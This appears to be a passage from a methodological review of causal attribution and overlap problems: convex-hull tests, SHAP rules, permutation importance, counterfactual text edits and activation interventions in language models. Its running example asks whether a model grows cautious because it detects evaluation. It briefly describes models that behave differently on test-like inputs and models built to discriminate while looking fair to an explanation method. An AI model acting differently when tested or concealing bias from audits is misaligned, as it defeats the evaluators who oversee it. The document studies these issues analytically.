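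### The dispute over the convex hull

In *A comment on diagnostic tools for counterfactual inference*, Sambanis and Michaelides (2008) objected that these tests raise false alarms. In their simulated data, the treated and untreated groups came from the same population, as they would in a randomised experiment, so there was no risk of the bias that extrapolation can cause. The tests often detected extrapolation anyway. They also found that more cases fall outside the hull when the sample is smaller, there are more variables, or the treatment correlates more strongly with the control variables.

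In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng replied that their critics had changed the meaning of extrapolation by measuring it against everything the population could produce, rather than against the sample in hand. Suppose a researcher has observations at 0, 1 and 3 and wants a prediction at 200. If the population follows a Poisson distribution, which covers all whole numbers from zero upwards, 200 is a possible value, but nobody should trust the prediction. They also defended the way the hull shrinks. Ten variables, each cut into ten bands, make ten billion cells, so a thousand cases leave almost all of them empty. Asking what happens when one variable changes while a closely correlated one stays fixed really is a harder question. They conceded that their tests may be too conservative for a researcher who is sure of the population, the form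 of the model and its stability, but thought such researchers rare.

An earlier round of the dispute contains evidence for both sides. In *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007), King and Zeng answered the charge that their test always fails on small datasets by running it on a randomised experiment about attitudes to trade. The share of altered cases inside the hull was 98.7 per cent with all 942 people, 78.7 per cent with a random 122 of them, and 50 per cent with 22. The test can therefore pass a small dataset. But the share inside the hull fell by about half even though discarding people at random introduces no confounding. This suggests that when a case is outside the hull, the answer depends on a model in this sample, which is a different problem from an effect that stays unknown however large the sample grows.

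For concepts in text, both problems can occur together. If all the evaluation prompts come from published benchmarks, the missing combination lies outside the sample's hull and the benchmarks cannot supply it. The objection by Sambanis and Michaelides does not apply in that case, but it is a strong objection to anyone who describes each text by thousands of numbers, finds that nearly every comparison falls outside the hull, and concludes that attribution is impossible even in a randomised experiment.

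### Why measuring more variables can make things worse

Researchers who worry about confounding usually adjust for more variables, which weakens overlap. D'Amour and colleagues worked out how severe this trade-off becomes under strict overlap, which requires every unit's probability of treatment to lie between a margin η and 1 − η.

Their main theorem limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ on average across the variables. For a margin of 0.05, equal-sized groups, and p variables with a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation within each group, the average difference in means can be at most about 4.1/√p. That is 0.41 standard deviations with 100 variables and 0.04 with 10,000. Strict overlap on 10,000 such variables thus requires two groups that look almost alike on the typical variable, as they would after random assignment. Data collected for another purpose will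 seldom meet this requirement. The limit applies to the population, so a larger sample does not relax it. Strong correlations among the variables do relax it, but they also mean that many of the variables largely repeat one another.

Another of their results is that, under strict overlap, no classifier can predict the treatment from the other variables with accuracy above 1 − η. In the running example, format alone predicts evaluation with 99 per cent accuracy, so the margin η cannot exceed 0.01. A researcher can run the same check on real prompts by training a classifier to predict the concept from all the other variables. High accuracy means that overlap is poor, and trimming the population to cases with better overlap may then discard most of it. At 99 per cent accuracy, for example, at most a fifth of the prompts can meet a margin of 0.05.

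The conflict eases if the treatment depends on only a few of the variables, because overlap on those few is then enough. But the researcher must also assume that adjusting for those few removes all the confounding, which D'Amour and colleagues warn may not be plausible.

### Why text is an extreme case

This conflict is most extreme with text. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) concerns the effect of an attribute of a passage, such as its tone, on some later outcome. The passage often contains information about everything that influences both the attribute and the outcome, which is a reason to adjust for all of it, but it also determines the attribute. Given the full text of a polite email, the probability that it is polite is 1, and there is no impolite email with the same text for comparison.

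Experiments in which a model writes the texts have the same difficulty. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) considers texts that researchers have steered towards more or less of a concept. Steering can also change other parts of the text, and ignoring those changes confounds the comparison. But if researchers adjust for the text's embedding, a list of numbers representing the whole text, they also adjust for the concept, and every probability of treatment becomes 0 or 1.

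A language model's own behaviour adds a further complication, because a tester and a customer can send exactly the same prompt. The model receives the same input from both, so it is equally likely to answer each cautiously. Being evaluated therefore has no effect when the text is held fixed. A researcher who attributes caution to evaluation must mean signs of evaluation in the text, and has to say which words count as signs and which count as format or topic. Until the researcher does so, holding "everything else" fixed has no definite meaning.

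Attribution is still possible in some text studies. A researcher who can separate the attribute from the rest of the text needs overlap only on the rest, which is why the 2022 paper calls the violation "apparent". According to *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, a simple comparison of averages is enough if the rest of the text has the same distribution whether the concept is strong or weak. Confounded concepts fail this condition by definition, so a researcher can use the result to design new texts but not to fix an existing collection in which every evaluation has a benchmark format.

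Extreme probabilities can also be an artefact of estimation. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) deals with treatments outside the text, such as a medical decision, where the text supplies the confounders. A few relevant words may influence the decision and leave its true probability well away from 0 and 1, while irrelevant and redundant words push the estimated probability towards those extremes. The paper addresses this by selecting fewer words. It distinguishes this problem from cases where the combination is missing from the process that produced the data, which selecting fewer words does not fix. A researcher whose classifier predicts a concept almost perfectly should therefore check whether it relies on a property such as format, which might itself cause the behaviour, or on incidental words that do not.

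### Given data and new data

The impossibility argument concerns what follows from a given body of data, and does not show that the missing data cannot exist. King and Zeng listed five responses for a researcher whose question is too far from the evidence: report the uncertainty, collect observations closer to the question, find a theory that favours one model, derive other predictions that the data can test, or ask a different question. They added that collecting closer observations is not always feasible. A researcher cannot, for example, make Canada an autocracy to observe the effects.

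A researcher with access to a language model can often fill in the missing combinations by writing benchmark-format prompts with no sign of evaluation and evaluations that look like casual messages. Testing 100 prompts in each of the two empty cells would narrow the range of 100 points to an estimate with a margin of error of at most about 7 points either way. The researcher would have to defend the assumption that the new prompts change one concept and leave the other alone. The estimate would also apply only to the finished model, not to what the model learned from evaluations in its training data.

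## The view that a trained model can be tested directly

The impossibility argument concerns a fixed body of data, but a researcher can run a trained language model on prompts that the data lack. People who hold this view therefore think that anyone with access to the model can test a combination that is missing from the data. They accept that the result describes only that model, because it is the one they want to explain.

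Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and distinguish a property of something in the world from the value that somebody feeds into the algorithm. Evaluations and benchmark formats may occur together in the world for many reasons, but those reasons do not confound the test, because the researcher chooses the inputs.

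### How a concept that the model ignores can get credit

Janzing and colleagues address a dispute about feature attribution, which divides a model's output on one case among its inputs. These methods measure an input's contribution by comparing the model's expected output with and without knowledge of that input's value, so they need a rule for filling in the inputs they leave out. Conditional attribution uses values that normally accompany the known ones, while interventional attribution draws values from the whole dataset regardless of the known ones. The theory behind SHAP, a popular attribution package, used the conditional rule, but its software used the interventional rule as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional rule is the correct one and that the theory should have used it too.

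The original 1,000 prompts, including the ten mixed ones, show why. Suppose a model's output is 1 for an evaluation and 0 otherwise, whatever the format, so that its average output is 0.5. Conditioning on benchmark format means looking only at the 500 prompts that have it, of which 495 are evaluations:

E[output | B = 1] = 495/500 = 0.99.

Setting the format means giving all 1,000 prompts a benchmark format and leaving evaluation as it was:

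E[output | do(B = 1)] = 500/1,000 = 0.5.

The first calculation attributes an increase of 0.49 to format. The second attributes no increase to it, which is correct because this model does not use format.

SHAP divides the credit using Shapley values, from game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For a prompt with both properties, the output is 0.5 above the average. Under the conditional rule, if format is revealed first, it gets 0.49 and evaluation gets 0.01. If evaluation is revealed first, it gets the whole 0.5 and format gets 0. The averages are 0.245 for format and 0.255 for evaluation. Under the interventional rule, evaluation gets 0.5 and format gets 0.

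Without the ten mixed prompts, four rules fit the data: the behaviour depends on evaluation alone, depends on format alone, requires both, or requires either one. Conditional attribution gives each concept exactly 0.25 under all four rules, because it uses only prompts on which they agree. Interventional attribution gives all the credit to evaluation under the first rule and all of it to format under the second, but gives each concept 0.25 under both the third and the fourth. Since the credit doesn't distinguish those last two rules, a researcher who runs the two missing combinations of evaluation and format should also report the model's answers to each.

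Conditional credit also depends on how finely the researcher labels the inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding a redundant input changes the credit given to the other inputs, even if the model behaves identically on every real case. If the researcher replaced "benchmark format" with two labels, "numbered question" and "lettered options", that always occurred together with evaluation, evaluation's share would fall from 0.25 to 0.17.

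Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and found that interventional attribution came closer to the true contributions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what interventional attribution gives for a linear model. The experiment confirms the algebra, but someone who prefers the conditional rule would reject the definition.

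According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two rules agree only when the inputs are independent of one another. When concepts are confounded, the choice of rule can therefore decide which concept gets the credit.

### Changing one concept by editing the text

A prompt has no switch for evaluation like the one in the calculation above, so researchers edit the text. For example, they might rewrite a restaurant review to praise the food instead of criticising it, and leave the comments on the service unchanged. The difference between the model's outputs on the two versions estimates the effect of that concept on that review. Abraham and colleagues used this approach to build the CEBaB benchmark in 2022. Human annotators edited short restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts, and the resulting differences in model outputs served as reference effects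 for judging explanation methods. Many popular methods did no better than comparing reviews with matching concepts.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that an annotator's edit only approximates how the text would have read if the concept had been different. Their benchmark instead generates both the original text and its counterfactual from a causal model that they specify, in which, for example, a nurse's age influences years of experience. They draw values for all the concepts, including some random noise, and GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a template that supplies the structure, and a persona that supplies personal details. To produce the counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same noise, template and persona. They turn off random sampling because otherwise changing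 one concept often produced an entirely new story.

The three datasets contain interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and job applicants' personal statements, and each dataset has 932 to 1,317 pairs of texts. Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They measured the distance between each method's estimate and the reference effect, where 0 is perfect. They also measured how often each method put two effects in the right order, where 1 is perfect.

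| Method | Average error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Match to similar existing texts, using a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Ask a language model to edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the activations (one dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Edits by a language model (here Gemini 1.5 Pro) identified the larger effect about as often as guessing would, which is about half the time. Such edits had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think they did well there because people and language models edit short reviews in much the same way, so imitating human editors led to good scores on that benchmark.

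However well matching works, it cannot help when a combination is missing from the data, because it pairs each text with an existing one that has the other value of the concept and is otherwise similar. A researcher with no benchmark-format prompts from ordinary use has nothing to match to, and must write or edit some.

### What an edit changes besides its target

The pairs in LIBERTy often differ in more than one concept, by design. If the noise is zero, moving a nurse from the youngest age group (24 to 32) to the oldest (46 to 55) also changes the nurse's experience from 4–9 years to 20–25. The pair shows the total effect of age, including its effect through experience. Someone who wants to separate evaluation from format needs a different estimand that holds format fixed.

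This difference does not seem to explain why the language model's edits did badly. On the personal statements, Toker and colleagues compared four ways of instructing the editor. Telling it to keep all other concepts fixed gave an error of 0.54 and the right order 58 per cent of the time. Letting it change the concepts that depend on the target gave 0.57 and 54 per cent, although that instruction matches the reference more closely. They call the latter instruction the best of the four and used it in the main experiments, but the former did better on both measures.

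An edit can also fail to change its target. When people checked the generated texts, they could find or infer 94 per cent of the intended concept values overall, but only 85 per cent in the personal statements. Other edits change more than their target. Suppose that a model responds only to the lettered-option format, which raises caution by 60 points, and that a fifth of the edits meant to remove evaluation also remove the lettered options. Caution then falls by 12 points on average, and the researcher wrongly attributes the drop to evaluation.

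Even so, edits reveal things about a model that its builders' data cannot. GPT-4o had no training on the nurse interviews, and Toker and colleagues measured how far its predictions of workplace violence moved when they changed a nurse's characteristics. On their scale, changing gender moved GPT-4o's predictions by 0.59, compared with 1.19 for DeBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned on the interviews. Changing age moved them by 0.30, compared with 0.76 for DeBERTa. They suggest that GPT-4o's later training made it less sensitive to demographic characteristics. However, changing race moved GPT-4o's predictions by 0.72, more than those of any other model they tested, which does not fit this explanation.

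### Running a model where it had no data

Even if a researcher edits an input perfectly, the model may behave oddly when the result is unlike its training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies this problem in permutation importance, a method that shuffles one input's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Shuffling breaks the link between that input and the others, so it produces combinations that are missing from the data. If a model used both pregnancy and gender, the method would test it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

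Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depends on ten inputs between 0 and 1 through a known linear formula. The first five inputs have a coefficient of 1, so they matter equally, and the other five have coefficients from 0 to 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases, and repeated this 50 times. When all the inputs were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three inputs with a coefficient of 1, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked all the inputs correctly.

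A simpler simulation shows where the error comes from. It has two correlated inputs, so the data lie along a diagonal, and the corner where the first input is high and the second is low is nearly empty. The outcome depends only on the first input. A decision tree can predict a value in that corner only by averaging cases from elsewhere. Some trees average cases where both inputs are high, and others average cases where both are low. The forest's predictions there therefore depend on the second input, although the true formula ignores it. Neural networks had a different problem. The predictions of one hundred networks differed more from one another the farther the inputs were from the data.

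Hooker and Mentch recommend either shuffling an input only among values that are plausible given the other inputs, or training a new model without the input's information. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) develops the first option. Its method converts each input to a normal distribution, predicts it from the other inputs, shuffles only the part the prediction misses, and converts the result back. On the ten-input simulation, the scores for linear models and neural networks nearly matched the correct ones.

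However, the correct scores had changed. With independent inputs, each of the first two has a true importance of 0.167. With a correlation of 0.9, restricted shuffling gives each a true importance of 0.033, though both coefficients are still 1. The restricted score measures only what an input adds to the information in the others. For the model that responds only to evaluation, free shuffling of the 1,000 prompts changes the output half the time. Restricted shuffling changes it only 2 per cent of the time, because it almost always replaces an evaluation in benchmark format with another evaluation. With no mixed prompts, restricted shuffling never changes the output, and both concepts score zero under all four rules. Researchers who restrict the shuffle therefore avoid extrapolation but give up trying to separate confounded concepts.

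Extrapolation can still produce absurd results. Borgonovo and colleagues applied SHAP to a linear regression with interaction terms that predicted house values in Boston. For a house valued at 8.8, in data averaging about 22.5, the calculation included a prediction of about −1,000. The model does return that number for the inputs SHAP gave it, but the number is very weak evidence of how the model values actual houses.

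### True to the model or true to the data

Hooker and Mentch judged the forests by the formula behind the data, which does not depend on the second input. But the forests do respond to that input in the empty corner, so a test that detects this response correctly describes the forests. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that researchers should choose the kind of attribution according to whether they want to explain the model or the data.

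Chen and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model. They ranked each applicant's characteristics by the credit each received, then set up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. In the second, the aim was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. The model tended to pick one gene from each correlated group, so interventional attribution gave the others no credit. Conditional attribution spread the credit across correlated genes and recovered more of the 40.

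To say that a finished model is cautious because of evaluation is to make a claim about the model, so the loan example is the closer parallel. Under the strict view's own definition, the claim also covers prompts outside the support of the data. A critic who accepts that definition cannot consistently dismiss the test because the prompt is unusual.

Safety tests are sometimes meant to measure behaviour on unusual prompts. A combination missing from a developer's test set may be common among users, who do not write their requests as numbered questions. For example, the models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code rarely misbehaved unless the prompt asked for Python code. This defence covers inputs the model might receive in use, including those an attacker might write, but not Boston houses with impossible characteristics.

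Two doubts remain even for realistic prompts. If a model becomes cautious when it receives a benchmark-format question in ordinary use, it may be reacting to the format or to the unfamiliar combination of format and setting. The researcher can check this with other prompts that are equally unfamiliar but change neither concept. The model may also behave differently on test inputs than on ordinary ones. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but looked fair under an interventional method, because they behaved differently on the unrealistic cases it generates. A language model could show a similar pattern without anyone intending it, if it responded differently to prompts that seem artificial.

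### Interventions on activations can also leave the data

Researchers who edit activations are testing the model directly too, and they face the same objection. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked whether common interventions produce activations that the model never produces by itself. They tested three methods on language models:

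- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions, as a steering vector does.
- The sparse autoencoder method replaces the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them.
- Distributed alignment search learns which directions in the activations carry a chosen variable, then replaces that part with the corresponding part from another input.

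They measured the divergence with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match another set. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with each other. The distance between natural and edited activations exceeded this baseline for all three methods. They caution that this does not show that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

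Divergence is common for a simple geometric reason. Suppose that a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates is guaranteed to stay within the natural set only if that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. This is essentially the overlap condition. If a network has one coordinate for evaluation and one for format, and its data contain only "both" at (1, 1) and "neither" at (0, 0), swapping one coordinate produces (1, 0) or (0, 1), which are missing from the data.

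For many claims, divergence is harmless if it does not affect the rest of the network. When the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, adding any v for which Wv = 0 leaves the product the same, since W(h + v) = Wh. A change can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the intervention changes only its size.

An intervention is harmful when it produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A whenever at least one of three units is active. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or the second unit, never the third. When the researcher adds the mean difference between the classes to two inputs of class B, the network assigns both to class A. But for one of them only the third unit is active, so the researcher has changed that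 decision without using the mechanism behind natural decisions.

Grant and colleagues support this reading by moving the edited activations to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural class A activations, after which the network no longer assigns them to class A. This check is less decisive than it looks, because that point is halfway between the two natural examples of class A, and a point inside a convex hull can be as unlike the activations a network normally produces as one outside it. Similarly, King and Zeng's hull test cannot detect where data are sparse inside the hull.

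Harm can also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the edited input belongs to class A in some contexts but switches to class C once a context value passes 0.75. Natural inputs would not switch below 1. A researcher who tested only low values would miss the problem, and nobody can test every context.

Grant and colleagues propose penalising interventions that move activations away from natural ones. For each edited activation, they average the natural activations that have the intended values of all the variables, and train the alignment search to keep the edited activation close to that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of this penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007,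 with accuracy above 99 per cent either way. The learned directions also transferred better to classes held out of training. Grant and colleagues say that hidden routes may remain even when divergence is lower, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless.

The penalty also requires natural activations with the intended combination of values. These were rare in the dataset for the language-model experiment, so Grant and colleagues generated an extra input for each intervention. Similarly, a researcher who wants to switch off the concept of evaluation but keep the benchmark format would need real benchmark-format prompts from ordinary use. They would have to add this missing combination to the data before they could trust the edit to the activations.

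## The view that assumptions can replace missing combinations

Researchers cannot always generate a missing combination. The texts may come from an old archive, the outcome may be how people responded to them in the past, or the question may concern training data that would be too expensive to change. Many researchers then turn to assumptions. Identifiability depends on assumptions as well as data, so a strong enough assumption can replace missing data, provided it is true.

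The simplest assumption is that effects add. Suppose again that the model is cautious on 90 per cent of prompts with both evaluation and benchmark format, and on 10 per cent of those with neither. Suppose the researcher also finds some benchmark-format prompts from ordinary use, and the model is cautious on 30 per cent of them. Only evaluations in another format are still missing, so r(A), the rate of caution on them, is unknown. Without further assumptions, the average effect of evaluation is 0.25 + ½ × r(A), which lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If evaluation adds the same amount in both formats, r(A) must be 0.90 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.70, and the effect is exactly 0.60.

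The data can hardly test the assumption of additivity, because an additive model fits any three rates perfectly. Only an implied fourth rate below 0 or above 1 would count against it. If both mixed combinations are missing, additivity implies only that the two effects sum to 0.80, which the researcher already knew. So even with an assumption about the form of the effects, the researcher still needs some separate variation in the data.

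Researchers have proposed more elaborate assumptions for text. A common one is that overlap fails for whole texts but holds for the few underlying factors that matter. Researchers who work on reward models call this condition latent positivity.

### Adjusting for less than the whole text

In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch ask how a polite tone affects how quickly an email gets a reply. Adjusting for the whole text would leave no rude emails to compare with the polite ones, so they propose adjusting only for the part that could cause confounding.

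They suppose that a writer chooses a tone, A, and other properties that may be correlated with it, such as the topic. Some of the text depends only on the tone, such as an added "please". Some depends only on the other properties, such as the name of a product, and some depends on both, such as an apology that suits only certain topics. R is all of the text except the part that depends only on the tone. Unlike the full text, R may leave the tone uncertain.

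Their estimand is the average, over polite emails, of

E[Y | R, do(A = 1)] − E[Y | R, do(A = 0)],

where Y is the outcome. This is a controlled direct effect: it measures what happens when the tone changes and R stays as it was in the polite email. It leaves out any influence that the tone has through the wording in R.

Gui and Veitch prove that the data identify this effect under three conditions. First, the text contains all the common causes of tone and outcome and divides up as described. Second, readers perceive the tone the writer intended. Third, overlap holds for R, meaning that 0 < P(A = 1 | R) < 1.

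The researcher does not observe R directly and does not need to. Let Q(1, X) be the expected outcome for email X with a polite tone, and Q(0, X) the expected outcome with a rude one. Once the tone is fixed, the tone-only words do not affect the outcome, so both numbers depend only on R. Adjusting for these two numbers is enough, and they leave out information that predicts only the tone.

The procedure has two stages. In the first, the researcher trains a small language model to predict the outcome, with one output for polite emails and another for rude ones. A third output predicts the tone, but its only purpose is to keep the network from discarding information about confounders. In the second stage, the researcher estimates g, the probability that an email is polite given its two predicted outcomes, and calculates

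effect = (1/n₁) × [Σ over polite emails of (Y − Q(0, X)) − Σ over rude emails of (Y − Q(0, X)) × g/(1 − g)],

where n₁ is the number of polite emails. The first sum compares each polite email's outcome with the prediction for a rude version. The second corrects for errors in those predictions, giving more weight to rude emails that resemble polite ones. This correction makes the result less sensitive to mistakes in the network. For valid confidence intervals, the network's error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows, whereas an estimate from the predictions alone needs it to shrink faster than n^(−1/2).

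Gui and Veitch tested the procedure on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music. The treatment was a five-star rating instead of one or two stars, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcome, with a true effect of either 1 or 0. Across eight settings, the average bias was between 0.002 and 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for the network's predictions alone. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect in 57 to 87 per cent of runs, while the intervals from predictions alone almost never did. They attribute the low coverage to the network's remaining errors.

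In this test, 60 per cent of the CD reviews and 80 per cent of the other reviews had five stars, so true overlap was good. The results therefore show only that the procedure can work when overlap merely appears to fail.

Gui and Veitch also analysed complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days, but the procedure estimated that politeness raised the chance by 20 points, with an interval of 17 to 23. They note that a positive effect matches intuition, but they had no experiment to check the estimate against. Their intervals were too narrow in the simulation, so this one probably is too.

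### A check that can pass when overlap fails

Overlap on R is the assumption that replaces the missing comparisons. Gui and Veitch point out that a researcher can check it by seeing whether g comes close to 0 or 1, as long as the network has estimated the two outcomes well. Those estimates are least likely to be good where combinations are missing.

Suppose a researcher applies the procedure to prompts in which evaluation and benchmark format appear either together or not at all. The network's output for evaluations is trained only on benchmark-format prompts, and it may learn to predict 0.90 for everything. The other output may learn to predict 0.10. Every prompt then has the same pair of predictions, g is 0.5 throughout, and overlap looks perfect. The formula gives evaluation an effect of 0.80. It would have given format the same effect if the researcher had labelled format instead, although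 the two together raise caution by only 0.80.

*The Confounder Trap* (2026) deals with learned representations of text that encode the treatment itself, so that overlap fails in the representation. It treats overlap in the representation as a separate assumption and calls it "uniquely fragile in text settings".

### Isolated effects and what a summary leaves out

In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) divide a text into the attribute under study and everything else. The isolated effect of the attribute is its average effect when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. They contrast this with the natural effect, in which the rest of the text varies as it normally does. With only "both" and "neither" prompts, the natural effect of evaluation is 0.80, but the researcher cannot determine the isolated effect.

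In Lin and colleagues' setting, researchers assign texts to readers at random, so the only possible confounders are other features of the text. A researcher has to represent those features by a summary, such as counts of certain kinds of words or an embedding. Lin and colleagues consider overlap a reasonable assumption because no summary is complete, and an incomplete summary cannot fully determine the attribute. This is true, but an incomplete summary can also leave out a confounder. A summary that omits format has excellent overlap for evaluation, but the estimate then includes the effect of format.

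They measure this cost as omitted-variable bias, the error from confounders that the summary leaves out, and bound it by

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

Here σ² is the average squared error in predicting the outcome from the attribute and the summary, and ν² is the average squared weight the method gives a text. The researcher chooses C_Y and C_D, which express how much the omitted information would improve the predictions of the outcome and the weights.

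For an average over all the texts, the weight is 1/P(A = a | summary), so ν² measures overlap. If the summary records format, ν² is about 25 times as large in the original 1,000 prompts as in a balanced design, the same factor as for the variance earlier. With the other terms unchanged, this makes the bound about five times as wide. The bound becomes infinite if the mixed prompts are missing. A richer summary usually lowers σ², because it leaves less out, but raises ν², because it reduces overlap.

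Lin and colleagues also calculate a robustness value, |effect|/(σν). This is how large C_Y × C_D must be before the bounds include zero.

Lin and colleagues first tested the method on Amazon reviews, with simulated helpfulness votes that depended on ten categories of words. They studied each category in turn and included between two and nine of the others in the summary. As they included more, the estimates moved closer to the true effect. Overlap worsened, but it had been good to begin with.

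Their other test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5 per cent of their starting weight, and a clinical trial provided the true difference between the drugs. Most summaries gave an estimate in the right direction, but every 95 per cent interval included zero as well as the true effect. For several summaries the estimate of ν² was negative, although ν² is an average of squares and cannot be negative. Lin and colleagues attribute these small negative values to noise, but warn that a negative value can also indicate a severe failure of overlap.

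To test how much omissions would matter, they removed information from one of the best summaries. Dropping word categories such as "exercise" barely moved the lower bound. Masking the names of the drugs, body weights, and words such as "gain" and "loss" moved it much further, but the bound stayed above zero.

This exercise is useful when the researcher can argue that an unlabelled concept is no more important than something they removed. The researcher cannot confirm that argument from the data, because C_Y and C_D describe information that the summary lacks. The lower bound also ignores sampling error, so an estimate can be robust to omission yet still be compatible with no effect.

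### Learning concepts from differences

Researchers use the next group of methods to look for concepts in a model's activations. If they could find separate directions for evaluation and format, they could change one without changing the other, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder does not guarantee separate directions.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train an autoencoder on the differences in activations between paired texts. In their example, one text describes a pretty pink round matte frame and the other an ugly grey round metallic frame. The adjective, colour and texture change, while the shape and object stay the same. They assume that activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Mc. If the concepts change by d, the activations change by Md, so concepts that stay the same contribute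 nothing to the difference.

The autoencoder compresses each difference into a list of concept changes and reconstructs the difference from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of concepts that change. In practice, it limits the total size of the changes instead, because that is easier to optimise.

Good reconstruction alone identifies the concepts only up to an invertible linear mixture, so each learned direction might change all of them. The limit on the number of changes removes this ambiguity, because mixing the true concepts makes the changes less sparse. The order of the concepts and the scale of each one remain unknown. The researcher still has to work out what each direction means, for example by adding it to the activations and reading the model's output.

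Besides linearity, the proof requires that different combinations of concept changes produce different changes in the activations. The pairs must also be diverse, meaning that for any two concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and others do the reverse. Each pair can still change many concepts, and the concepts can be correlated. Finally, the sizes of the changes must vary continuously. This excludes strict yes-or-no concepts, though Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues mention a weaker, more technical version of the condition.

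Concepts that always shift together stay merged. Suppose evaluation shifts the activations by *a* and format shifts them by *b*. If the two always change together by equal amounts, every difference is a multiple of *a* + *b*, so the data contain only one direction. If they change together by varying amounts, the differences span the plane that contains *a* and *b*. But any two independent directions in that plane reconstruct the differences perfectly, and almost every difference needs both of them, so the limit on the number of changes gives no reason to prefer *a* and *b*.

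Pairing texts at random does not create the variation the method needs. In the original 1,000 prompts, about 49 per cent of random pairs differ in both concepts and 2 per cent differ in exactly one. Every pair that differs in exactly one includes one of the ten mixed prompts.

Researchers can check the diversity condition only for concepts they have labelled, because without labels they cannot see which concepts changed in a pair. The method's benefits also vary between datasets. On simple word pairs whose concepts were correlated but changed one at a time, it recovered the concepts far better than standard sparse autoencoders did. On a dataset about refusal, its learned dimensions correlated at 0.62 with the concept labels, compared with 0.61 for a standard sparse autoencoder and 0.90 for a probe trained on the labels.

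### Using behaviour to separate concepts

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses differences in a model's behaviour to decide which concepts to separate. In its example, a model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender. For occupations in between, such as accountant, it answers yes more often for men. This gives four groups of behaviour, depending on occupation and gender.

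A concept is a causal differentiating concept between two groups if changing its value can move some example from one group to the other, and changing any other single concept never can. Goyal and colleagues assume that every concept they want to recover is one for some pair of groups. They also assume that the log-odds of each behaviour depend linearly on the concepts.

Their method adds a small layer to a language model and trains it to predict the behaviour group. For each pair of groups, training also searches for a change along one dimension that takes some example in the first group to an example in the second. Predicting behaviour alone identifies the concepts only up to a linear mixture and a constant. Adding the requirement that the change be along one dimension identifies them up to order and scale. On real biographies with simulated behaviour, the learned dimensions had a correlation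 of 0.81 with the true concepts in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.54 without the requirement. The simulation satisfied the requirement by design.

The assumption also narrows the possibilities when two concepts always occur together. Four rules fit the "both" and "neither" prompts. The assumption excludes "both required", because under that rule adding one concept to a "neither" prompt would not produce caution, and "either suffices", because under that rule adding either concept would. "Evaluation alone" and "format alone" remain, and the assumption does not determine which is correct. Two groups of behaviour form only one pair and so give only one dimension, which the researcher could name after either concept.

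Goyal and colleagues then studied refusal in Llama-3.1-8B using harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and "pseudo-harmful" prompts, which look harmful but are not. They sorted the prompts into three groups by the model's probability of refusing and trained a two-dimensional layer on those groups, without labels for which prompts were harmful. When they trained the layer only to predict the groups, harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts differed along both dimensions. Adding the one-dimension requirement aligned the differences with the axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic.

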